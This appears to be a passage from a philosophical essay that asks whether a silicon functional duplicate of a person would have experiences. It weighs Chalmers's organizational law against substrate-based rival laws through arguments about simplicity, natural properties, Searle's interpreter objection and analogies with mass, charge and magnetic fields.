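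Block agrees that a common material basis is a large part of our reason for attributing consciousness to others, but he denies that it is the whole reason. People also infer similar causes from similar effects, and the common cause of similar behaviour could be consciousness itself, realized in two different ways. He also points out that behaviour can reveal a good deal about internal structure. For example, researchers worked out the basic two-stage mechanism of colour vision from behavioural evidence before they knew the relevant physiology.

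McLaughlin's examples count against any suggestion that our ordinary practice already ignores material, but they do not refute law O, since the robot baby need not be a functional duplicate of the human baby.

### One law against many rivals

Chalmers considers X-factors one at a time. Each is less plausible than no X-factor, so he concludes that the best hypothesis has none. It could still be more likely that there is some X-factor than that there is none, as an invented calculation shows.

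Suppose that law O and its rivals fit the data equally well, so that the data do not change their relative probabilities. Suppose also that simplicity makes each rival 8 times less probable than O at the start, that no two of these laws can be true together, and that one of them must be true. If there are k rivals, the probability of O is

P(O) = 8 / (8 + k).

| Number of rivals | Probability of law O | Probability of each rival | Probability that some rival is true |
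|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

If law O is 8 times more probable than each of its rivals, it has a probability of 8/9 against one rival but 8/18, or about 0.44, against ten. So Chalmers could be right that O is the best single hypothesis even if O is probably false.

A defender of law O can object to the assumption that every rival has the same probability. There are unlimited possible X-factors, and most are as implausible as being Australian. If the first rival has 1/8 of O's probability, the next 1/16, the next 1/32 and so on, all the rivals together have only 1/4 of it, and O's probability is 0.8. Inventing more absurd conditions therefore has little effect on O's probability. It doesn't raise it much, because the absurdity of the Australian condition is no evidence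 against the others. The result depends on how many rivals deserve serious consideration. People have proposed living cells, electromagnetic fields and quantum processes, among others.

The simplicity argument also depends on how one assigns the initial probabilities. Someone might give law O a probability of one half and give the other half to the general idea that material matters. If she divides that second half equally among ten specific substrate laws, O is ten times as probable as each of them, and if she divides it among a hundred, O is a hundred times as probable. O's probability is one half in both cases, so the larger ratio reflects only how finely she divided the other half.

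Not every X-factor would deprive the silicon duplicate of experience. If the X-factor were being within a hundred million miles of a star, a duplicate on Earth would have it, since the Earth is about 93 million miles from the sun. To judge whether the duplicate sees red, we should therefore compare all the laws on which it does, including O and the law about stars, with all the laws on which it does not.

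### When the material does some work

Some views that sound like rivals to law O may not add a condition to it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses the claim, sometimes presented as "the biological view," that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being would lack consciousness because consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of carbon. The paper suggests that this claim fits better with panpsychism. Defenders of the biological view are more likely to say that carbon is a better building material because its bonds are stronger and it oxidizes to gases, whereas a silicon person in an oxygen-rich environment would exhale solid silicon dioxide (sand).

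This claim is about which materials can realize a certain organization, and law O is compatible with it. Chalmers makes the same point about organizational invariance in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*. If engineers discover that silicon cannot duplicate the function of neurons, the principle applies to fewer systems but remains true.

A related argument tries to show that a substrate condition is always either unnecessary or part of the organization. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that defenders of biological naturalism must identify the causal role that makes features of living material, such as metabolism, membranes or neurotransmitters, relevant to consciousness. If one of these features is essential because of what it does, a description of the relevant organization should include it. If a different medium can play the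 same role, the difference in material is not decisive. The paper objects that appealing to biological material as such does not explain why that material is necessary.

In the case of the woman and her duplicate, the argument would require the engineers to copy more of her biology if that biology affected how her brain works. This demand is reasonable and probably rules out several rivals. It has less force against a theorist who thinks that some quantity matters in its own right, whatever role it plays.

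The complaint that the theorist has not explained why her condition is necessary also applies to Chalmers, whose basic laws have no deeper explanation. He grants that ultimate laws will always seem arbitrary at some point. He can still object that a substrate law is more complicated than its competitor, but not merely that it leaves a connection unexplained.

Biological naturalists may also refuse to separate organization and material in the way the X-factor argument requires. The abstract of a keynote talk at ESPP (2026), a conference for philosophers and psychologists, attributes to Block the usual picture of the dispute, on which the question is whether the computational role or the material realizer determines consciousness. The speaker proposes instead that roles and realizers are inextricably related in living, conscious beings. If so, nobody can first describe the organization and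 then ask whether to add biology. But the proposal needs to show more than that the two are hard to separate in practice, because law O concerns any system that has the organization. If the relation makes a non-neural duplicate impossible, the proposal is compatible with O. It contradicts O only if such a duplicate is possible but unconscious.

### Why simplicity should count as evidence

The argument assumes that a simpler law is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This is not obvious. Simpler theories are easier to use, and people enjoy them, but neither fact is a reason to expect the world to be simple.

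Chalmers replies that nobody can do without the assumption. For any scientific theory, one can construct an ad hoc alternative that fits the same observations, such as the hypothesis that the universe began fifty years ago. Scientists also prefer certain simple theories of quantum mechanics to contrived ones that make the same predictions. People who believe in causes, or in a world outside their own minds, rely on similar reasoning. Chalmers says that all of them assume the world is a simple and reasonable place, and that without this assumption "anything goes."

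He applies the same defence to other minds. He objects that solipsism is arbitrary, since there is no reason why only one person should be conscious, and that it makes the laws of nature vary from place to place, since a physical duplicate of me elsewhere would have no experience. He thinks we can justify our belief in other people's experiences by finding regularities in our own case, supposing the simplest uniform laws that would explain them, and applying those laws to everyone else. In his view, this is the best solution to the problem of other minds we are likely to get.

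A supporter of law B can accept much of this defence. Law B is the same everywhere and treats physical duplicates alike. One can reject solipsism on the ground that the same physical conditions should always bring the same experience, but this principle doesn't settle whether physically different systems have the same experience. Someone can therefore doubt law O without taking seriously the idea that the world is fifty years old.

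But the principle about physical duplicates does not establish that other human beings are conscious, because no two human beings are physical duplicates. They differ in their genes, their blood groups and the size and shape of their brains. Solipsists could restate their theory as a uniform law that awareness brings experience only in a brain with exactly this genome. To reject this law, a supporter of law B has to say that the genome is an arbitrary addition, as Chalmers says about neurons. This seems to be the best point in favour of the X-factor argument. Everyone who believes in other minds uses this kind of reasoning to extend consciousness from one brain to eight billion, and those who stop at living neurons need to explain why they stop there.

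They might find one in the philosopher Elliott Sober's view, which Block discusses, that we attribute mental states to other people because a common cause is a good explanation of their similarity to us. Block observes that evidence against a common cause could undermine such reasoning, for instance evidence that two creatures have no shared ancestry or that their similar behaviour has a different scientific basis. Human beings share an ancestry and a basic type of nervous system. A silicon duplicate would share neither with us, though its organization would resemble ours because engineers had copied it from one of us. The stopping point is therefore not arbitrary, but it only marks how far the evidence extends. It gives the supporter of N a reason to stay undecided about silicon, but gives the supporter of law B no reason to say that the duplicate lacks experience.

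Chalmers also values simplicity for the sake of explanation. *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* compares a theory of consciousness to Newton's theory of gravitation. Newton could have tabulated how long apples take to fall from various heights, but he explained their fall by a much simpler law. Like that table, a list of brain states and their experiences would explain very little. This is a good reason to look for compact laws, but it does not favour O over B, because both cover the same human cases. How simple each is depends on how one measures simplicity.

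Physicalists also use simplicity against Chalmers, objecting that a theory with basic experiences and extra laws is less economical than one with physical facts alone. Gertler argues that this objection depends on substantial assumptions that nobody can justify empirically. Chalmers holds that simplicity ranks only theories that accommodate the data, and that the existence of experience is one of the data. He is consistent on this point, but a supporter of law B could use the same defence if she had an independent reason to think her extra condition is needed, which she has not produced so far.

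Simplicity can be a guide to the truth only if there is a truth to find. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, argues from a materialist standpoint that science cannot pinpoint a specific material property that constitutes being conscious or seeing red. He thinks this is because our concepts of conscious states are vague in certain crucial respects, not because the facts are hidden. If he is right, there may be no definite answer to whether the duplicate sees red, and a simpler law would not supply one.

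Block agrees that some questions of classification have no answer until people decide how to use a word. Whether heavy water counts as a kind of water, for example, depends only on how broadly we define "water." He denies that consciousness works like this. Even if people agreed to call only creatures with neurons "conscious," they could still wonder whether the android's state feels the same as theirs.

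## Whether laws about organization are simple

The argument against X-factors rests on the assumption that law O is simpler than law B. Law O is shorter when it is written as "E goes with F" and law B as "E goes with F in living neurons," but the length of a statement depends on the speaker's vocabulary. Suppose a community has no word for organization F, but uses "neurF" for things that realize F in living neurons and "altF" for things that realize F in any other material. They would write law B as "E goes with neurF" and law O as "E goes with neurF or altF," so O would seem to have a needless addition.

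Most readers will feel that this vocabulary is rigged. Anyone who uses simplicity as evidence has to explain why the vocabulary is rigged and show that "F" is a better word.

### Natural properties and the best system

The philosopher David Lewis gave an influential explanation in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he held that any set of actual and possible objects has a matching property, the property of belonging to that set. So there is a property that only Neptune and your left shoe have. Properties are abundant on this view, and most of them mark no real similarity. Lewis called the few that do perfectly natural properties, and mass and charge are the usual examples.

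Lewis used natural properties to define laws. He compared true systems of statements about the world by their simplicity and their strength, meaning how informative they are. "Everything is identical with itself" is very simple but rules nothing out, while a list of every event in history is very informative but far too long. The best system has the best balance of simplicity and strength. Its axioms are the basic laws, and the regularities that follow from them can be non-basic laws.

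Without a restriction on vocabulary, a trivially simple system could count as best. For any complicated system S, one could define a predicate "X" that applies to all and only the things in possible worlds where S is true. The single axiom "everything is X" would then be as strong as S. Lewis rules this out by requiring that the axioms mention only perfectly natural properties.

Lewis thinks physicists discover natural properties along with the laws, and that a good reason to believe in an unsuspected natural property is that no satisfactory system of laws is possible without it. This helps naturalistic dualists, who in Lewis's terms believe in natural properties that physics leaves out. They can put experience into a basic law without breaking his rule, but they still need a natural property for the physical half of the law.

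Lewis's account is not a guide to which of two laws to believe, because it compares only true systems. If engineers one day build a silicon duplicate and it lacks E, law O is false, however simple it is. If no non-neural duplicate ever exists, O and B both fit everything that ever happens, and the balance of simplicity and strength determines which of them is a law, because on Lewis's view there is nothing more to being a law. Philosophers who think that laws are something beyond the pattern of events, as David Armstrong did, can treat simplicity only as a clue to what the laws are.

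Craig Callender, Jonathan Cohen and Markus Schrenk drop the restriction to natural properties. On their proposal, which Backmann and Reutlinger describe and criticize in *Better Best Systems*, a generalization is a law of a particular science if it belongs to the best system stated in that science's own predicates. Neuroscientists have the word "neuron," so law B would be simple for them to state. In a science of abstract causal patterns, law O would be simpler. If each science has its own measure of simplicity, neither law is simpler without qualification. The X-factor argument therefore needs a standard like Lewis's, and to meet it a defender of law O has to spell out what "F" abbreviates.

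### The length of an organizational law

The defender first has to choose a level of detail. Chalmers usually works with neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion of them, so even one line for each function f_k would make law O 86 billion lines long, and the law would cover only the woman's experience at one moment.

Organizational invariance is short because it leaves all of this out. Under this principle, functional duplicates have the same experiences, but it doesn't specify which ones. In this respect it resembles determinism, which is a claim about what the laws of physics are like, not one of those laws. Chalmers accepts that his principles leave much open, including what kind of organization brings experience and how simple an organization can be before experience disappears. A supporter of law B can offer the principle that functional duplicates made of living neurons have the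 same experiences, which is only a few words longer.

Researchers also disagree about the right level of organization. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five: outward behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the whole organism, and the organism in its environment. When they applied their method to current language models, the estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and weighted each level. "Experience depends on organization" therefore covers several possible laws. The choice among them also affects the dispute with law B, because fewer materials could realize the organization at a finer level. If the relevant level were that of molecules, perhaps only living tissue could realize it in practice.

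The law also needs a rule for when a physical system realizes an organization. Chalmers requires the system's parts to follow the specification reliably from any starting state, and adds that each component should correspond to a separate region of the system. The rule is for systems with a finite number of parts, each with a finite number of relevant states, so it would need changing if the continuous variation within neurons matters. Chalmers says one might tighten or loosen the rule for various purposes.

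Which systems a law about organization covers can depend on its exact wording. Chalmers imagines a tiny demon in a skull who keeps a slip of paper for each neuron and updates each slip according to what is written on the others. He counts this as a realization of the brain's organization because the slips affect one another through the demon. Someone who required the parts to act on one another directly would disagree, and might also exclude an ordinary computer running a neuron-by-neuron simulation, since its memory locations affect one another through a processor.

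Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, argues that organizational views need extra constraints of this kind, because a computer might have the right organization but have it in the wrong way. He concludes from earlier proposals that the parts that play the functional roles must have some sort of integrity. Every such constraint is a condition on the physical system, so a critic could call it an X-factor. Chalmers can answer that it only clarifies what "realizing" means. This answer is convincing if there are reasons for the constraint that have nothing to do with consciousness, rather than just a wish to avoid attributing experiences to slips of paper.

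An invented measure shows how these costs affect the comparison. Let L be the length of a law written out in full in natural terms, and suppose that each extra binary digit halves the law's initial probability. Law O contains the specification of F and the realization rule R. Law B contains both of these and a definition of living neurons, N. Then

P(O) / P(B) = 2^(L_B − L_O) = 2^(L_N).

The enormous length of F cancels, because both laws contain it. Law O still beats B, and by a wide margin, since a definition of living neurons in the language of physics would be very long. Law Q need not mention F at all, so here nothing cancels:

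P(O) / P(Q) = 2^(L_Q − L_F − L_R).

This measure overwhelmingly favours law Q if the quantity Q has a short definition and law Q can account for as many of the known facts as its rivals.

### Whether organization depends on an interpreter

John Searle raises a more basic objection in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He says that the wall behind him is running the WordStar word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. If the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any that the brain runs. He concludes that computation exists only relative to an observer who treats certain physical states as symbols, so it is not a physical feature that scientists could discover in a brain the way they discovered that the heart pumps blood. In an exchange with Chalmers that The New York Review of Books published in 1997,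 Searle raised the same objection to functional organization. If he is right, law O has no definite physical condition, so the question of how simple it is doesn't arise.

Chalmers's realization rule answers the objection about the wall as well as the one about the pail of water. The wall's molecules may match one run of WordStar, but they would almost certainly not have matched the run that different keystrokes would have produced. For a system of a thousand parts with ten possible states each, Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy the rule at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

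Searle expected this reply. He grants that causal restrictions could probably stop every wall from running every program, but says the deeper problem remains, because a physical state counts as computational only when somebody assigns it a role. Chalmers concedes that an observer chooses which of a system's many organizations to pay attention to, but denies that this choice affects whether the system has them.

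Chalmers has the stronger argument in this exchange. Searle originally argued that people define computers by assigning 0s and 1s, whereas they define carburettors and thermostats by their physical effects. Functional organization in Chalmers's sense is like a carburettor in this respect, since its definition mentions only how some states cause others. In the 1997 exchange, Searle instead said that something is a thermostat only to someone who can interpret or use it as one. That may be true of the word "thermostat", which implies a purpose, but a metal strip that bends and closes a circuit when the room cools will do so whether or not anyone is using it.

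### The problem of the physical correlate

J. J. C. Smart, an early defender of the view that sensations are brain processes, wrote in 1959 that he could not believe in ultimate laws connecting simple things with configurations of perhaps billions of neurons. Schaffer turns this reaction into an argument against naturalistic dualism, which he calls the problem of the physical correlate. He thinks the physical condition in a basic psychophysical law must be natural enough for such a law, so it cannot be a higher-level property or a long list of unlike cases. It must also accompany human experiences, because the law is supposed to explain them.

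Schaffer supports the demand for naturalness with an example from quantum mechanics. In John von Neumann's version of the theory, a system changes in one way until somebody measures it, and then in another. Physicists now widely agree that "measurement" has no place in a basic law. They would think even less of a theory on which activity in the visual cortex triggered the switch. Replacing a higher-level term such as "pain" with a list of the particle arrangements that realize it would not help, because those arrangements vary in countless ways between people and within one person over time.

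He uses philosophers' stock example, that pain goes with the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. The real correlate is more complicated, and he chose this one only because it is familiar. The table applies his two demands to several possible conditions for pain.

| Physical condition | Natural enough for a basic law? | Goes with human pain? |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of negative charge | Yes | No |
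| Firing of C-fibres | No, higher-level | Yes |
| Playing the role of detecting bodily damage | No, higher-level | Yes |
| A certain pattern of integrated information | No, higher-level | Yes |
| Any of the particle arrangements that realize the firing | No, a long list of unlike cases | Yes |

Neural and functional conditions fail for the same reason, so the problem gives a supporter of law B no reason to prefer neurons to organization. Nor can a supporter of law O object that "neuron" is too high-level a word for a law, since "F" is no better. Schaffer thinks that functional terms describe the correlations best, but his argument doesn't depend on this. Law Q has the same problem if Q is a complex pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field. If Q is a basic quantity such as charge, it is natural enough, but a law on which every electron has a pain would not explain why people have pains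 when they do.

The fourth condition in the table comes from Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far the parts of a system form an integrated whole. Some dualists hope to combine it with the idea that physics is ultimately about information, so that an informational condition would count as basic. Schaffer replies that even then the basic items would be single bits, whereas the theory's measures are complicated functions of many bits. He quotes William Seager's complaint that basic laws mentioning functional roles are like declaring that being a telephone is a fundamental feature of the world.

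Dualists have other options, but Schaffer thinks each has a serious drawback. They could attribute experiences to particles and add principles about how these combine into human experiences, but those principles would need higher-level conditions too. They could also write a separate law for every particle arrangement that goes with pain. Each law would be natural enough, but there would be an enormous number of them, and they would capture no similarity between two nearly identical brains except their shared effect.

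Dualists could also reject the demand for naturalness. Pautz doubts that basic laws about higher-level properties are impossible, since there could be a world where any system that reached a certain complexity was annihilated. He thinks the only case against such laws is a presumption that nature is simple and uniform. If he is right, Schaffer's problem is itself an appeal to simplicity, and it counts against both O and B. Schaffer allows that physicists sometimes accept a less natural quantity in return for a simpler system. Acceleration, for instance, is derived from position, but physicists accept it in F = ma because the equation is so compact. Nobody has offered an equation about organization that brings a comparable gain in simplicity.

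### Fitting the laws on a T-shirt

Schaffer's problem arises for a single law, such as one about pain, but another difficulty concerns the whole set of psychophysical laws. Chalmers thinks the basic ones, like those of physics, should be short enough to print on a T-shirt. His critics doubt that this is possible, an objection philosophers call the T-shirt problem.

A compact theory would need a systematic way of describing all experiences, so that one formula could cover them. Colours can be placed in a three-dimensional space, but the theory would also have to cover smells, pains and moods. Robert Adams asked in 1987 whether there is a single natural order in which the taste of anise might come between blue and the rotten-egg smell of hydrogen sulphide, and he thought there surely was not. Noa Latham argued in 2000 that there would still be an enormous number of basic dimensions of experience,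 and so in effect an enormous number of laws. Pautz adds that a basic law would have to describe brain states in microphysical terms, and that these descriptions would be extremely long.

Much of this difficulty lies on the side of experience, so it affects all three candidate laws. Whether a law's condition mentions organization, neurons or a field, the law must still specify which condition goes with anise and which with blue. Structural coherence partly answers the difficulty for supporters of organization, because one short principle covers every sense. But the principle leaves out the qualities themselves, and a supporter of law B can adopt it for creatures with neurons.

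Some physicalists face the problem too. Schaffer holds that physical facts ground mental ones (roughly, that mental facts obtain in virtue of physical ones) and that principles of grounding connect the two. He admits that those principles may be just as hard to state compactly. Pautz agrees, and argues that only physicalists who identify experiences with physical or functional states avoid it.

### From non-basic laws to basic ones

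Chalmers concedes much of this. He writes that it would be "odd" if the universe had basic laws connecting complex functional organizations with experiences, and he expects laws like O to follow from simpler ones. This answers Schaffer's complaint about law O, because higher-level terms are acceptable in a non-basic law. The basic law still has to meet Schaffer's two demands.

Chalmers suggests that basic psychophysical laws concern information. A light switch can stand at infinitely many angles, but the light is on for all the angles down to about a third of the way and off for the rest, so the switch has only two states that differ in their effect on the light. He calls states that make a difference in this way information states, and he proposes that information has both a physical aspect and an experiential one. Functional duplicates have corresponding states that make corresponding differences,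 so a law of this kind could imply organizational invariance. Chalmers describes these ideas as the most speculative in his book and the most likely to be entirely wrong. They also may not satisfy Schaffer, since the state in which the light is on covers infinitely many angles that belong together only because of their effect on the light.

If law O is non-basic, its simplicity is weaker evidence than it seemed. In the 1820s Georg Ohm found that the current through a metal wire is proportional to the voltage across it. A physicist who had tested only metals might have left the word "metal" out of the law, as the people with only iron objects did with "iron." But the proportionality fails in a diode, a component that lets current pass easily in only one direction. The basic laws that govern the electrons in both are the same everywhere and include no terms for metals or diodes, but they imply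 that Ohm's regularity holds in one material and fails in another.

An exception for a particular material can thus make a non-basic law longer without adding anything to the basic laws. Chalmers's comparison with Newton's third law is misleading here, because the third law is an axiom of Newton's theory and an exception for gold would add a clause to a basic law, whereas Chalmers places the organizational laws at a higher level. Suppose the true basic law links experience to some physical quantity that living neurons carry in the right pattern and silicon chips do not. Law B, or something close to it, could then be a correct non-basic law even though no basic law would mention neurons.

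This does not make law B likely. Its supporters need to explain what basic law would confine E to neurons, and they can't yet. But nobody has an established basic law from which O follows either. The relevant comparison is between complete candidates for the basic law, each with its consequences for human beings worked out, and at present only sketches exist.

Some philosophers deny that a higher-level law needs deeper laws to support it. According to *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, we should expect a complex world to contain reliable generalizations that the fundamental laws do not guarantee. Law O could then be a law of psychology that no deeper law supports, and its defenders would not need to find a basic law. A naturalistic dualist can hardly accept this, because if experience is a basic feature of the world, some basic law has to connect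 it with the physical features.

Chalmers requires the basic laws to entail the non-basic principles. This is a fair test as applied to human beings, and supporters of all three laws can accept it. But if the basic law also had to imply that silicon duplicates have the same experiences as the humans they duplicate, every law about a quantity that chips lack would be ruled out before anyone had compared it with its rivals.

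## The comparison with mass and charge

Physics offers a precedent for laws about particular quantities. Newton's law of gravitation gives the attraction between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

and Coulomb's law gives the force between two bodies with charges q₁ and q₂ as

F = k q₁q₂ / r².

Neither formula includes a term for how the parts of a body affect one another. A kilogram of clockwork weighs the same as a kilogram of scrap brass. Physicists do not consider gravitation arbitrary on the grounds that it depends on mass and not on organization. A defender of law Q can ask why a law that ties experience to some physical quantity should seem any more arbitrary.

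Chalmers treats experience as a basic feature of the world, like mass and charge, and expects its basic laws to resemble those of physics. This comparison is awkward for him because no basic law of physics mentions functional organization. If psychophysical laws are like physical laws, we should expect them to be about quantities, and a law about organization needs a special defence.

Many ordinary properties also depend on more than organization. Chalmers calls a property organizationally invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, and he accepts that most properties are not like this. In two of his examples, an aeroplane on the ground keeps its causal organization but is not flying, and a digestive system whose parts have been gradually replaced with metal no longer digests anything. Piper (2011), in *The "Human Mental State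 Multiple Realizability in Silicon Thesis" is False*, objects that these changes do not preserve the relevant organization, because the grounded plane has lost the flow of air over its wings and the metal parts have lost the enzymes. But even if engineers counted the air and the enzymes as components and realized the whole pattern in a computer, the computer would not fly or digest anything.

Chalmers therefore needs a reason to think that experience is unusual. He argues that experience accompanies awareness, which is organizationally invariant by definition. He also relies on thought experiments in which surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with chips.

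### A wire and a beam of light

Suppose an electrician connects a battery, a bulb and two switches in a row, so that the bulb lights only if both switches are closed. The circuit computes the logical function AND. Suppose the current is 1 ampere when the bulb is on. The magnetic field at a distance r from a long straight wire carrying a current I is

B = μ₀I / (2πr),

where μ₀ is a constant equal to about 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units. At 1 centimetre from the wire,

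B = (2 × 10⁻⁷ × 1) / 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ tesla,

or 20 microtesla. In central Europe the horizontal part of the Earth's field is also about 20 microtesla. If the wire runs north–south and a compass lies 1 centimetre below it, the needle turns by about 45 degrees when someone closes both switches.

The same circuit can be built with a beam of sunlight in place of the wire, shutters in place of the switches and a white screen in place of the bulb. The screen lights up only if both shutters are open. The optical circuit computes the same function, and at this level of description it has the same organization, because it also has two components with two states each and an output that depends on them in the same way. But it carries no electric current, and the compass needle does not move. Light is an electromagnetic wave, but its magnetic field reverses hundreds of trillions of times a second, much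 too fast for a needle to follow.

The field can also occur without the organization, since a plain wire with no switches has the same field if it carries 1 ampere. The field's strength is proportional to the current and inversely proportional to the distance from the wire. Nobody thinks the law of magnetism is arbitrary because it leaves out the optical circuit, or that it would be a better law if it covered everything that computes AND.

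The law ignores material as well as organization. A copper wire, an aluminium wire and a tube of salt water have the same field around them if they carry the same current. The example therefore supports laws about quantities, like Q, but gives little support to law B. A magnetic counterpart of law B would be "circuits that compute the AND function have a field around them, but only if they are made of copper," which is false.

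### Exceptions and quantities

One way to tell whether a term is an exception to a law or part of its subject is to remove it and see what is left. Removing the exception for gold that Chalmers imagines in Newton's third law leaves a complete and simpler law, but removing the charges from Coulomb's law leaves only k/r², which is not a law about anything.

The same test reduces law B to law O but leaves law Q with no physical condition. Chalmers's complaint about needless complication therefore applies to B but not to Q.

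Early students of electricity replaced a list of materials with a quantity. In 1600 the English physician William Gilbert listed substances, such as amber and glass, that attract light objects after rubbing, and others, such as metals, in which he could not produce the effect. In the 1730s Charles Du Fay found that metals also become electrified if they rest on an insulating support, which keeps the charge from escaping. Once physicists had the concept of charge, their basic law needed no list of materials. A supporter of law B might hope that "living neurons", like Gilbert's list, is a rough first description of where some quantity occurs. But the example also suggests that other materials might be able to carry that quantity.

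A law can be absurd even if it has no exception like the one for gold. An example is a law that makes the vividness of experience inversely proportional to one's distance from the nearest star. So a defender of law Q also has to justify including the quantity in the law.

### Tests for an ad hoc condition

Charge deserves its place in Coulomb's law for reasons that suggest three questions to ask about any proposed condition:

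- Does the property do independent work, so that scientists need it to explain other things?
- Does the effect vary with the amount of the property when other things stay the same?
- Is the property natural, in the sense of marking a real similarity?

Physicists use charge to explain lightning, chemical bonds and much else, and it is a standard example of a natural property. Doubling the charge on one of two bodies doubles the force between them. Experience does not vary with distance from a star in this way. The Earth is about 3% closer to the sun in January than in July, and nobody reports that colours look more vivid in January.

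The table applies the questions to some conditions that people have proposed for experience.

| Proposed condition | Independent work | Experience varies with its amount | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Yes, in chemistry | No | Yes, as a chemical element |
| Living neurons | Yes, but through their organization | Not simply with their number | No, a varied biological kind |
| Metabolism | Yes, in explaining life | Only loosely | No, many different reactions |
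| Strength of an electromagnetic field | Yes, throughout physics | No | Yes |
| Pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field | Disputed | Probably | Doubtful |

A brain contains about as much carbon in dreamless sleep as it does when awake. Chandaria and colleagues describe "carbon chauvinism," the idea that only carbon can support life and consciousness, as more a stance than a theory. They argue that even if carbon-based biology is the only known route to consciousness, we can't conclude that it is the only possible one unless someone finds a specific property that consciousness requires and shows that only carbon-based biology can have it.

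Neurons explain how people speak, move and remember, but they do so through their effects on one another, which law O already takes into account. The number of neurons matters less than one might expect, because about four fifths of them are in the cerebellum, and people born without most of it are still conscious.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), a prominent defender of the view that metabolism matters for consciousness, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Saad's post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* collects objections from people who replied to the article. Matthias Michel observes that the processes that regulate a living body continue when consciousness is absent. People under general anaesthesia still breathe, and dreamless sleepers still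 fight infections. Steve Fleming and Nicholas Shea ask for evidence that the proposed features occur only when consciousness does.

The brain uses less energy in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, which is a point in favour of metabolism. But neurons use much of that energy to signal to each other, so the brain's organization changes too. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes that it is unclear why metabolism should be so important, and that artificial systems might have metabolisms too.

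Electromagnetic fields look more like the quantities in physics, but their strength alone does not seem to matter to experience. Just outside the head, the brain's magnetic field is around 10⁻¹³ tesla, about 200 million times weaker than the field 1 centimetre from a wire carrying 1 ampere. Patients in hospital scanners lie in steady fields of 1.5 or 3 tesla. Some feel dizzy when they move their heads, but they do not report that red things look blue.

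Field theorists therefore appeal to patterns. Chandaria and colleagues describe Johnjoe McFadden's proposal that consciousness is integrated information in the brain's overall electromagnetic field. When many neurons fire together, their small fields combine into a larger one, which slightly affects when other neurons fire. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* mentions another attraction of field theories, which is that fields spread almost instantaneously while signals cross the gaps between neurons relatively slowly. It also reports proposals that consciousness depends on the topology of the fields, meaning the features of their shape that survive stretching and bending.

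These advantages make it harder to argue that the field matters in its own right. Speed, integration and influence on neurons are things the field does, so they belong in a sufficiently detailed description of the brain's organization, as the useful effects of metabolism or membranes do. Similarly, if the compass needle operated a third switch, the optical circuit would no longer have the same organization as the electrical one. This argument does not apply to a field with no effect on the neurons, but such a field would add nothing to an explanation of what the person thinks or says.

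A theorist could still insist that experience depends on the field, regardless of the field's influence on neurons. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) takes this possibility seriously for gravitational as well as electromagnetic fields. Brain activity slightly disturbs both, and sufficiently precise measurements of the disturbances could in principle reveal the state of the brain. Experience would then be associated with an after-effect of brain activity. The paper admits that this may sound fantastic, but argues that a theory of consciousness should establish what experience depends on rather than assume it. Gravitational disturbances satisfy the demand for naturalness at least as well as anything else in the brain but have no known role in what neurons do, so a property's naturalness does not guarantee that it has a causal role in brain activity.

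### Biology as function and biology as material

People who think that biology matters usually leave the comparison with mass and charge implicit. Searle did so in his 1997 exchange with Chalmers in The New York Review of Books, where he compared consciousness with digestion and photosynthesis. He argued that quite specific neurobiological processes cause consciousness. His evidence was that a general anaesthetic or a blow to the head removes it, and that it returns when some of the processes start again. But an anaesthetic changes both the chemistry of neurons and how they affect one another, so this evidence does not show which change matters.

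Searle expected early explanations to mention synapses, peptides and ion channels, and thought scientists might later find more general principles. He accepted that people might build a conscious machine from non-biological materials, as they have built artificial hearts that pump blood, but the machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's.

Chalmers replied that nobody in the dispute denies that brains cause consciousness, and that the question is which of their properties are responsible. He called the appeal to the right causal powers true but trivial, because these turn out to be the powers to produce consciousness. The criticism is fair, since explaining a wire's magnetic field by its power to produce one doesn't show that the field depends on current. Searle's example of the artificial heart doesn't help him much either. A device can replace a heart if it pumps blood properly,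 whatever its material, so the example fits law O better than a law about neurons.

Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness* distinguishes two views. Some theorists think computers cannot achieve a broad kind of functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires. Others think a computer could match a conscious animal in those respects and still lack consciousness, because it lacks certain low-level processes. Schwitzgebel suggests that one might read Godfrey-Smith as holding the first view, Searle the second, and Block as exploring both.

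Law O already allows living tissue to matter because of what it enables a system to do, so only theorists who think the material itself matters need the comparison with mass and charge. Saad uses "biological tethering" for views on which experiences depend on functional states that the laws of nature allow only a functioning brain to have.

Low-level processes can also be functional in Chalmers's sense. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is that consciousness might require many processes to run in parallel, which a fast serial computer only imitates. The parallel and serial machines differ in organization even though they behave alike. A machine that matches a frog's broad abilities need not be a functional duplicate of the frog.

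Peter Godfrey-Smith presses this point in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023). He doubts that a perfect functional duplicate in different material makes sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. If one process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the copy works slightly differently, and many small differences can accumulate. Chalmers replies that biological processes are noisy, so a copy need only stay within the range of variation that the original already shows. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they are used, so comparing single operations misses differences that build up over time.

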